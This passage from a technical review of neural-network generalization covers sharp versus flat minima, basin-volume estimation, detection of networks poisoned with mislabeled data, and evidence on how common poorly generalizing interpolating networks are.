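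Language-model training shows the same dependence. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that weight decay has less influence as the learning rate falls toward the end of a run. These models train on far more data than they have weights, so overfitting is unlikely, and the paper attributes the benefit of weight decay mainly to its effect on the course of training. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that an effective learning rate governs how the loss falls during pretraining. Both papers support the reviewers' suspicion that weight decay can act through the size of the steps, but they study models very different from a ResNet-18 that has memorized its training set.

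Weight decay may also change which regions training passes through. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that it slows the usual rise in sharpness during training. Enough weight decay made the sharpness level off well below $2/\eta$ in fully connected networks, while in convolutional networks it damped the oscillations near that limit. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) is more relevant to recovering from a bad start. It reports that weight decay during pretraining makes language models better at adapting afterwards. Weight decay might therefore prevent some of the damage if it is used while the network memorizes the random labels, a stage in which Liu and colleagues used plain SGD.

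Liu and colleagues' training curves suggest that the early part of the second stage matters. One reviewer pointed out that with the full recipe, training accuracy plateaus below 100% until the learning rate drops, whereas plain SGD has already fitted the data by then. Those extra epochs of large steps could erase what the network learned from the random labels. But the experiments kept each addition on for the whole second stage, so they can't show when it was needed. Switching weight decay off at epoch 150 in some runs, and introducing it only at that point in others, would test this.

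## Can bad minima be told from good ones without test data?

Measurements on the training data alone can sometimes distinguish bad minima from good ones. Networks trained on a poison set usually sit in sharper minima than ordinary networks, with narrower margins and smaller basins. But networks that generalize poorly after first being trained on random labels can sit in flatter minima than good ones, and some very good networks have small basins. These measurements can help to compare networks that share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, but they can't show that a single network generalizes.

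### Curvature

If the weights move a short distance $s$ from a minimum along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the training loss rises by about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$. Two common measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, called the trace. The Hessian of a network with $n$ weights has $n^2$ entries, so computing it in full is practical only for small networks.

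Wu and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian for a network with 3,781 weights, whose Hessian has 14.3 million entries. Most of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Among networks with 100% training accuracy, the largest eigenvalues were much larger in those that generalized badly.

For their ResNet-32, with half a million weights, they used a shortcut. If $v$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and

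$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

takes only two gradients to compute. They averaged over 100 such vectors. In both the small and the large networks, higher curvature went with lower test accuracy. The relationship had some scatter, and in the small networks curvature was almost useless for telling apart minima that generalized about equally well.

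They also give a theoretical reason for the link. In a two-layer network, let $B$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, $c$ the vector of the hidden units' biases (the constants added to their inputs), and $I_c$ the average of $\nabla_c f\,\nabla_c f^{\mathsf T}$ over inputs. Then

$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2 \le \lVert B\rVert_F^4 + \lVert I_c\rVert_F^2.$$

The left side measures how quickly the output changes with the input. When the network fits the data closely under squared loss, $I_c$ is roughly proportional to the curvature with respect to the biases. Low curvature therefore implies a smooth function only if the first-layer weights are also small.

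### Margin

The margin of a training example is its distance from the nearest class boundary. Huang and colleagues use margins to explain why bad minima tend to be sharp. A small change in the weights shifts the boundaries slightly. If the boundaries are far from the training examples, every predicted label stays the same. In a poisoned network, many examples are so close to a boundary that a small shift changes their predicted labels.

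When a network has only two inputs, one can plot its decision boundary and see the margin. For images, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, propose estimating the margin from the Hessian. They found that its top eigenvectors align with the loss gradients of inputs on the boundary. Their method picks the training examples whose gradients align most strongly with the top eigenvector, in either direction. It then adjusts an artificial input until its gradient aligns as closely as possible, which should place it on the boundary. The estimated margin is the distance from the artificial input to the nearest chosen example. On a two-dimensional checkerboard of clusters, the method correctly gave the wider margin to the network with the less linear boundary.

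### Basin volume

The basin of a minimum is the region around it where the training loss stays below a cutoff, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.1. To estimate its volume, they drew 3,000 random directions $\phi$ and measured the distance $r(\phi)$ from the minimum to the point where the loss reached the cutoff. The volume is

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb E_\phi\bigl[r(\phi)^n\bigr], \qquad \omega_n = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)},$$

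where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With two weights, $\omega_2 = \pi$, and the formula gives the area as $\pi$ times the average squared radius.

The exponent makes small differences in width enormous. A basin that is 1% narrower in every direction has 90% of the volume if the network has ten weights. If it has a million, the ratio is

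$$0.99^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-4365}.$$

Huang and colleagues varied the poison factor to get networks with different test accuracies. On both the swiss roll and SVHN, networks with lower test accuracy had smaller basins, and this pattern held for several cutoffs. On SVHN, the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones. Huang and colleagues use this gap to explain why ordinary training avoids bad minima, an idea called the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the earlier evidence on this idea as seemingly contradictory.

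A difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to a difference of only about 9% in radius if the SVHN network had 269,722 weights. That is the size of the version of ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

### Errors in the volume estimate

Because the formula raises each radius to the power $n$, the longest radius dominates the average. With a million weights, a radius 1% longer than the others contributes about $10^{4321}$ times as much as each of them. The estimate depends almost entirely on the longest of the 3,000 sampled radii. Scherlis and Belrose saw this even in a network with 4,810 weights. In their unpoisoned ConvNeXt, a single outlying direction determined the estimate when they sampled directions uniformly.

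The estimate is also nearly always far too low. Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with half of its semi-axes of length 1 and the other half of length 100. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the semi-axes. But a random direction from the center has components along all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. An estimate from typical directions is therefore too small by a factor of about $10^{850{,}000}$. The formula is correct on average only because of extremely rare directions that no realistic sample contains.

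Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the change. They find these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already stores. This gives larger estimates, which are probably closer to the truth, since the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$. They can't tell how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

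Another error comes from measuring along straight lines. The method counts only the points that a straight path from the minimum can reach without crossing the cutoff, which form a star-shaped region. If a low-loss valley curves, the estimate leaves out the part beyond the bend.

Measuring the whole region wouldn't help, because its volume is often infinite. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, prove this for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless all the weights in one of its layers are zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the second layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the low-loss region extends forever. If flatness is defined by this volume, all these minima are equally flat. Unused inputs have a similar effect. In a dataset of small handwritten digits,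 Scherlis and Belrose found several pixels that no validation image used, so the weights attached to them could take any value.

They therefore weight each point by its probability density under the Gaussian distribution from which training draws its starting weights. The weighted volume is always finite and equals the probability that a random draw of the weights lands in the region.

### Detecting poisoned networks

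Scherlis and Belrose also defined the region by how little the network's class probabilities changed, instead of by low loss. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from the original probabilities had to stay below 0.01. This definition requires inputs but no labels. With 1,024 held-out CIFAR-10 images as inputs, the fully trained poisoned ConvNeXt had a smaller volume than the unpoisoned one, whichever way they sampled directions.

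They then repeated the measurement on the clean training images. The two networks behave almost identically on these images, so training accuracy would not distinguish them, but the poisoned network had a smaller volume. This is the most direct evidence that one can recognize a bad minimum without test data, though it comes from comparing two networks whose history was known.

The same comparison would have given the wrong answer earlier in training. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run, and its volume fell below the unpoisoned network's only around step 30,000, when its validation and poison losses also diverged. Volume tends to shrink as a network learns, and poisoning had slowed learning. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so comparing volumes makes sense only for networks that fit the training data equally well.

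Fan and colleagues used the loss-based definition with 500 random directions. They found that adding about 3% poison visibly shrinks the basin, which suggests that the measure is fairly sensitive. They attribute the few exceptions on CIFAR-10 to errors in the estimate and to their networks' low test accuracy. Even with all 50,000 training images, their fully connected network reached only 52.8%, which left less room for the poison to reduce accuracy.

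### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues also showed that rescaling layers can make any minimum look sharp. In the earlier model with output $ab$ and a target of 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at $(1,1)$ is $a^2+b^2 = 2$. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 keeps the output at 1 but raises the eigenvalue to 100.01. In the same way, any good ReLU network with some curvature can be rescaled, without changing its outputs, until it is sharper than any given bad network. In deep networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. High curvature alone therefore doesn't imply that a network generalizes poorly.

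Wu and colleagues reply that training starts near zero and usually ends with small weights, so extremely rescaled copies don't arise in practice. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling also changes the gradient, yet nobody treats that as an argument against gradient descent. Both replies are reasonable for ordinarily trained networks but weaker for networks first trained on random labels, which can end up with much larger weights.

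Fan and colleagues corrected for scale by multiplying each random perturbation by the norm of the group of weights it applied to, so that larger weights moved further. They found the same main trends without this correction, but with more variation between runs. They also calculated that in a model with output $ab$, the star-shaped region has the same area at every rescaled copy. They don't know whether this holds for larger networks.

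Other measures combine curvature with the size of the weights. In the $ab$ model at a perfect fit, the curvature with respect to $a$ is $b^2$. Multiplying it by $a^2$ gives $(ab)^2 = 1$, however the weights are rescaled. Relative Flatness applies this idea to one layer of a network, and the Fisher–Rao norm combines all the weights with their gradients. Rescaling the weights doesn't change these measures, but that doesn't guarantee that they track generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they do so.

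### Flat minima that generalize poorly

Sabanayagam and colleagues trained networks from the random-label start of Liu and colleagues and measured the curvature. The networks were small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Data | Start | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Share of eigenvectors involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes of points in the plane | Ordinary | 0.176 | 0.114 | 0.055 |
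| Three classes of points in the plane | Random-label | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.156 |
| MNIST digits 0, 1 and 7 | Ordinary | 6.29 | 3.76 | 0.037 |
| MNIST digits 0, 1 and 7 | Random-label | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.109 |

The networks that generalized worse were flatter by both standard measures, whereas Wu and colleagues found the opposite with an attack set. The ordinary MNIST runs varied a lot, but the difference was clear on the points in the plane.

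Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that curvature depends heavily on how long a network trains, since the bad networks had trained for the most epochs. This is plausible under cross-entropy, because longer training tends to make predictions more confident, which lowers the curvature. On the points in the plane, the random-label start also led to weights whose norm was about five times as large, and low curvature is weak evidence of smoothness when the weights are large.

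The measure in the last column of the table did rank the networks correctly. It is the share of Hessian eigenvectors that align noticeably with the gradients of the training examples. A convoluted boundary has many separate sections, which take more eigenvectors to describe. The measure can miss complexity far from any training example. On the checkerboard data, it also barely distinguished a narrow-margin boundary from a wide-margin one that generalized better. The eigenvectors take a lot of computation for large networks, and Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the measure's values are comparable only between networks with the same architecture and training data.

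A bad minimum can even be as flat as any minimum that fits the data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network under squared loss. Each input is a string of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label $y$ is the product of the first two. The bad minimum is a network with one hidden unit for each training example, active only on that example. It fits the training set perfectly and outputs zero on every other input.

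To see why this network is so flat, consider a unit with incoming weights $w$ (including its bias) and outgoing weight $a$. Write $x'$ for the input with a 1 appended for the bias. At a perfect fit, the trace is twice the average squared gradient of the output. If only this unit is active, its output $a\,(w\cdot x')$ must equal $y$, and the squared gradient is

$$a^2\lVert x'\rVert^2 + (w\cdot x')^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\lVert x'\rVert\,|y|.$$

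Rescaling the unit can make the two terms on the left equal, and the two sides are then equal too. Wen and colleagues prove that no network of this type can have a trace below the bound, however many units are active. For $d = 30$, the smallest possible trace is $4\sqrt{31}$, or about 22.3. The memorizing network has this trace, and so does a network with four active units that computes the correct rule for every input. Yet with 100 training examples, the memorizing network is wrong on all the other inputs, more than a billion of them.

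Wen and colleagues then trained such networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighborhood of the weights. Compared with gradient descent with weight decay, SAM found a much flatter minimum that generalized much worse. Small changes to the architecture reversed this result. When the first layer has no biases and there are enough training examples, all the flattest minima generalize, and SAM found one of them. With a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs for each input, some of the flattest networks still only memorize the training data, but SAM found a network that generalized almost perfectly, so its success there must depend on something besides flatness.

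*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) studies convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. It proves that a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent reaches a flat minimum, but that this minimum can generalize worse than the solutions found by ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

### Sharp minima that generalize well

Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labeled data. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached about 67% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached about 98%. They then measured the basin around each network's minimum using only the training loss on the 60 images, which both networks fit. The network trained on less data had the larger basin. Its average, shortest and longest radii were all larger, so the result doesn't depend on a few outlying directions. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

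This weakens the evidence from poisoned networks. Networks that have fitted extra wrong labels and networks that have fitted extra correct ones both have smaller basins than a network trained on the original set alone. Someone with only the networks and the 60 images could not tell which kind of extra data had shrunk a basin. Poison shrinks basins more than the same amount of correct data does, but using that difference requires knowing how much extra data there was.

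Keeping the training data the same doesn't entirely remove the problem. In modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, a network may fit its training examples long before it does well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the basin shrank steadily. This probably happened because the network replaced memorized answers with a simple general method that requires more precise weights.

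Some problems also have no good solution with a wide margin. Huang and colleagues arranged two classes in rings and narrowed the gap between the inner rings. A circular boundary through the gap would have been correct but very close to many points. SGD found boundaries that stayed away from the more numerous class and isolated individual points of the other class. These boundaries had wider margins around most points but the wrong overall shape.

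Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, separate the effects of margin and memorization on sharpness. Using 100 points on two circles, they first replaced some labels with random ones, and the minima became sharper by both Relative Flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. They then kept the correct labels and narrowed the margin by moving the circles closer together. Sharpness rose again, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. This increase was much smaller than with random labels, by orders of magnitude for Relative Flatness, so extreme sharpness may still be a sign of memorization.

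They also trained image networks with weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using the same starting weights and order of examples for each comparison. The regularized networks often ended in sharper minima than the unregularized ones but did better on the test set. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that SAM led to larger basins and better test accuracy. Both results can be right because the two studies use different measures and networks, but someone choosing between training procedures would draw opposite conclusions from them.

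### What the measurements can be used for

The measurements are most useful when the architecture, the data and most of the training procedure stay the same. In that setting, Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches gave larger basins and better test accuracy on MNIST. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the size of the training set. A reasonable way to check a suspicious network would be to train several ordinary networks from different seeds to the same training loss, then see whether the suspicious network's basin is far smaller. This should catch a poisoned network. It might miss a bad network from a random-label start, since low curvature could give that network a large basin. Measuring the basin volumes of such networks would settle this.

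No fixed threshold could replace the comparison, because estimated volumes grow with the cutoff and the number of directions sampled, and depend strongly on the size of the dataset. On MNIST, Fan and colleagues found that the longest radius falls roughly as the number of training images to the power $-0.18$, so going from 60 to 60,000 images cuts it to about 28%. For their network of about 235,000 weights, the volume shrinks by some 129,000 orders of magnitude, even though the larger dataset gives the better network.

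When fresh labeled examples are available, testing on them is far simpler. With 100 random test images, the margin of error on accuracy is at most about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. That would be enough to detect the poor generalization of Liu and colleagues' network, whose 56% accuracy was 29 points below that of ordinary training.

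## How common are bad minima among networks that fit the data?

How common bad minima are depends on the amount of training data, the architecture and how the weights are sampled. With a few dozen training images, most networks that fit the data generalize much worse than the ones SGD finds. In the largest direct comparison, the gap was smaller at 600 images but still present. Such experiments require far too much computation for a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, so the evidence for networks of that size is theoretical and indirect.

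### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that training finds good minima mainly because they fill far more of weight space than bad ones. Researchers use the name for two different claims. Huang and colleagues compared single minima and found that good ones had much larger basins. Pakman and colleagues instead ask what share of all interpolating weights generalize well, wherever in weight space they lie. For a cutoff $r$ on the true risk, the share of bad ones is

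$$\Pr_{\theta\sim P}\bigl[\,R(\theta) > r \;\big|\; \hat R_S(\theta)=0\,\bigr],$$

where $P$ is a distribution over weights fixed before anyone looks at the data, called the prior.

The size of basins alone doesn't determine what share of the networks that fit the data are bad, because the share also depends on how many basins of each kind there are. If a good minimum has a basin 1,000 times as large as a bad one, but there are a million bad basins for every good one, bad weights still make up 99.9% of the total. Nobody has counted the basins of a realistic network, so the share has to be tested separately.

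Guess and check directly tests how common bad minima are. The procedure draws weights from the prior, discards them if the network gets any training example wrong, and repeats until a draw fits the whole set. As Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, this is equivalent to a single draw from the prior restricted to weights that fit. The procedure uses no gradients, so the test accuracy of the networks it finds depends only on the architecture, the prior and the data.

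The drawback of guess and check is the number of tries it takes. Labels chosen by coin flips match 32 two-class examples once in 4.3 billion tries on average, and random labels from ten classes match 30 examples once in $10^{30}$. The method has therefore been limited to tiny training sets, usually with two classes.

### Guessing compared with SGD

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran this test on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer.

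This comparison was only between networks with similar training loss. Larger weights can make the loss of an interpolating network arbitrarily small, so they first normalized the weights of each layer and then sorted the networks into bins by loss. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have higher losses. This matters because the volume hypothesis is about typical interpolating networks, and comparing within bins removes much of the difference between typical networks and the ones SGD finds.

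Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that SGD's advantage over guessing weights at random depended on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test set and the guessed networks 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%, while the average for guessing stayed about the same.

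The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guessing, because rescaling a layer of this kind of ReLU network never changes its predictions. When the weights are large, the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every example correctly, so SGD effectively stops while the decision boundary is still close to the examples.

Peleg and Hein also dispute Chiang and colleagues' finding that wider guessed networks did better at a given normalized loss. Chiang and colleagues normalized by dividing the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This product tends to overestimate how steep the function is, and the overestimate grows with the rank of the weight matrices, so networks of different widths in the same loss bin are not really comparable. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest measured slope of the output with respect to the input, wider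 guessed networks did worse at a given loss. Average test accuracy, which needs no normalization, rose with width for SGD and changed little for guessing.

These results are evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, in which a typical interpolating network generalizes as well as one trained with SGD. But a guessed network still generalized from 16 images without gradients, reaching 82.8% accuracy where chance is about 50%. Part of the generalization therefore came from the architecture, and SGD added to it.

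### Estimating volumes without guessing

With larger training sets, the regions of weight space that fit the data are far too small to find by random sampling, but methods from statistical physics can estimate their volume. The logarithm of such a volume is called entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated it for a small fully connected network that separates points on spirals. Among weights with zero training error, the most common test accuracies were very high, and they rose with network depth.

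Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to several tasks. They confined the weights to a box and estimated how much of the box gives each combination of training loss and test performance. At a given training loss, they compared the most common test performance with that of trained networks. For a network with 362 parameters and 250 MNIST training images, the most common test accuracy was about 76%, against 68% for SGD. They call this kind of gap a high-entropy advantage. The version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it is larger in narrower networks.

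Typical networks may also differ from trained ones in ways that test accuracy doesn't measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares the two on modular arithmetic. After the networks had learned the task, they were made to memorize new, noisy data. The typical (high-entropy) networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75%.

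### Counting binary networks

Peleg and Hein had found typical networks worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues had found them as good or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement, so they tested sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

They used binary networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count. The base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, which gives about $10^{22{,}866}$ possible networks. They wanted to know $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it with a random walk, starting from $g = 1$ everywhere and an update factor $f = e$:

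1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new counts $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\bigl(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\bigr)$. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate $g$ for the current pair of counts by $f$, and record a visit to that pair.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the visit counts and replace $f$ with its square root. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

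At first the walk spends most of its time at the pairs shared by the most networks. Each visit raises the estimate for that pair and makes the walk less likely to return to it. The walk visits all pairs equally often only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies among several walkers that occasionally exchanged networks, and they restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a window ten percentage points wide. The longest run still took 645 hours.

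Each cell in the table gives test accuracy in percent for the typical interpolating network, full-batch gradient descent, and SGD, in that order. The typical network's accuracy is the one at which the count of interpolating networks peaks. The deeper model has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
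|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
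| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With 30 MNIST training images, the typical base network's test accuracy is 30 points lower than that of a network trained by gradient descent. This gap is slightly larger than the 29 points between Liu and colleagues' random-label network and an ordinary one, so bad minima are typical in this setting. With 600 images, the typical base network is only 13.5 points worse than gradient descent. Interpolating networks also differ less from one another in test accuracy as the training set grows.

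### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The gap between the typical network and the trained ones is always smaller at 600 images than at 30, but at 600 the typical network still trails both training methods in all six rows, by 5.4 to 13.5 points. The gap also doesn't always shrink steadily: for the deeper network on MNIST, the gap to gradient descent falls from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rises to 12.6. Those runs varied by four to six points, so the rise may be noise.

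Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, but the ratio of error rates can still grow. With 30 training images from MNIST, the typical base-model network made 1.7 times as many test errors as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training images therefore depends on the dataset and the measure.

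Data size does not account for the results of Yang and colleagues either. Their training sets ranged from 40 to 2,500 examples, which overlaps with the range in the table. With 250 MNIST images, their typical network beat SGD by about 8 points, whereas with 300 images all three binary networks did worse than SGD, by 6.5 to 14.9 points. Yang and colleagues used networks with hundreds of continuous weights and matched them by training loss, while Pakman and colleagues used networks with tens of thousands of binary weights and required only that they make no training errors. Network size is a plausible cause, since the high-entropy advantage shrinks in wider networks and SGD may do poorly in very small ones. Applying both methods to the same network and the same 250 images would be a better test than adding more data.

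The effects of width and depth are just as unsettled. Widening the network improved typical accuracy in most of the binary experiments, but it barely changed the results of guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Adding depth consistently made the results of guessing worse in their experiments, but it helped on the spirals and had mixed effects in the experiments in the table.

### Why a typical network might generalize

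There is a simple argument for why bad minima should become rare. Suppose that a share $p$ of all weights under the prior computes the correct function. These weights fit every correctly labeled training set, so the interpolating weights always make up at least a share $p$ of the total. A network with a true risk above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Averaged over training sets, the share of bad networks among those that fit is therefore at most

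$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p}.$$

If the correct function occupies a fraction $p = 10^{-30}$ of weight space and "bad" means a risk above 10%, then 700 examples are enough to push the share of bad networks among those that fit the data below 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. A large network can express far more bad functions than a small one, but the bound stays the same if the correct function occupies the same fraction of weight space.

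Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-Uniform Bias* that the correct function can have a large enough share. According to Madhow and Wang, their result assumes that each weight takes one of finitely many values, that the labels contain no errors, and that a much smaller "teacher" network computes them exactly. The larger network can represent the teacher in an enormous number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can take any value without changing the output.

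Madhow and Wang's own proof, for continuous weights, shows where this freedom comes from. They give the extra units strongly negative biases, so these units always output zero and their outgoing weights have no effect. In a layer 1,000 units wide that contains a teacher 10 units wide, about 990,000 of the million connections are free. The other 10,000 must stay close to the teacher's values or close to zero. A network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that contains a teacher of width $w$ has roughly $wWD$ constrained weights, and the upper bound on the risk is roughly $wWD/n$ times logarithmic and other factors.

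This bound is much better than one that depends on all $W^2D$ weights, but it is still weak for real networks. With ten layers of width 1,000, $wWD$ is 100,000 even if a teacher only 10 units wide could classify the images, so the guarantee is vacuous for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Label errors weaken it further. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, Madhow and Wang's bound levels off at around $W\epsilon$, which for a width of 1,000 exceeds 1 when more than one label in a thousand is wrong. A typical network's actual error may be far below these bounds, which only limit how high it can be.

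Without assuming a teacher, Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, start from the share $g$ of all weights whose true risk is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible. They prove that

$$\frac{\text{mean volume of bad minima}}{\text{mean volume of all minima}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{g}\,e^{-\varepsilon n/2},$$

where bad minima are those at least $\varepsilon$ worse than the best possible risk. This is a ratio of two averages over training sets, not the average share for a given training set. The average share could be larger if bad networks dominated precisely when few weights fit the data. The bound carries over if there is no negative correlation between the share of bad minima and the total volume. Martinetz and Martinetz argue that this is plausible and found no violations in their experiments, but they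 leave it unproved.

They tested the idea by guessing networks' weights and checking whether the networks fit the training data. With 24 MNIST images of ones and twos, about three quarters of the guessed networks had test errors below 20%. They also guessed weights for VGG19, which has 140 million parameters, to tell motorcycles from airplanes. With ten training images per class, the networks that fit averaged 75% test accuracy. SGD reaches up to 95% with twenty images per class, which they consider consistent with a rough extrapolation of their results.

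The bound is hard to apply because nobody knows $g$ for a hard problem. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $g$ equal to one in a million, 185 examples bring the ratio below 1%. If $g$ were $10^{-10{,}000}$, it would take about 230,000 examples. For a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the chance that random weights work well could easily be that small.

### A case where typical networks fail

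Alexander and colleagues prove that a typical solution can generalize no better than chance in matrix factorization, where a product of weight matrices must reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. They assess generalization only on aspects of the matrix that the measurements leave undetermined.

As the factors get wider, the solutions found by guessing generalize worse, until they are no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The theorem covers linear, tanh and sine activations. With two linear factors, this happens because each entry of their product is a sum of many random terms. In a very wide network the entries therefore behave like independent Gaussian numbers, and fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights does generalize in this problem, so the optimizer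 makes the difference here.

Depth has the opposite effect from width. For linear activations and a normalized Gaussian prior, guessing generalizes perfectly in the limit of many factors. This is probably because one direction tends to dominate a product of many random matrices, so the prior favors low-rank answers. The width theorem requires an antisymmetry that ReLU lacks, so it doesn't show that wide image networks are typically bad. But it does rule out any general claim that overparameterization alone makes bad minima rare.

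### "Typical" depends on the prior

The share of bad minima depends on the prior as well as on the network and the data. For example, a classifier might label a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as positive if it exceeds a threshold $t$. The correct threshold is 0.5, and the training set has a negative example at 0.01 and a positive one at 0.6. Any $t$ between 0.01 and 0.6 fits the training set, but if the inputs are uniformly distributed, thresholds below 0.2 have a risk above 30%.

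If $t$ is a single weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, 32% of the interpolating thresholds are this bad. If the model instead computes $t$ as the product of two such weights, the figure is 55%, and with three weights it is 75%. All three models can express the same classifiers and differ only in how much of weight space each classifier takes up.

Peleg and Hein found similar test accuracies for guessed networks under uniform and Gaussian priors. But the studies draw weights from binary values, from a box or from the surface of a sphere, and these distributions may not match the one that training produces. Pakman and colleagues add that "generalizing well" can't explain anything by itself, because it also depends on the unseen data. They see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, which helps when the true rule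 is simple.

### Training is not a random draw

Knowing the exact share of bad minima wouldn't tell us where a particular training run ends. Martinetz and Martinetz acknowledge that SGD does not reach minima in proportion to their volume, but argue that it would need an "exponential" bias to keep reaching the tiny fraction that are bad.

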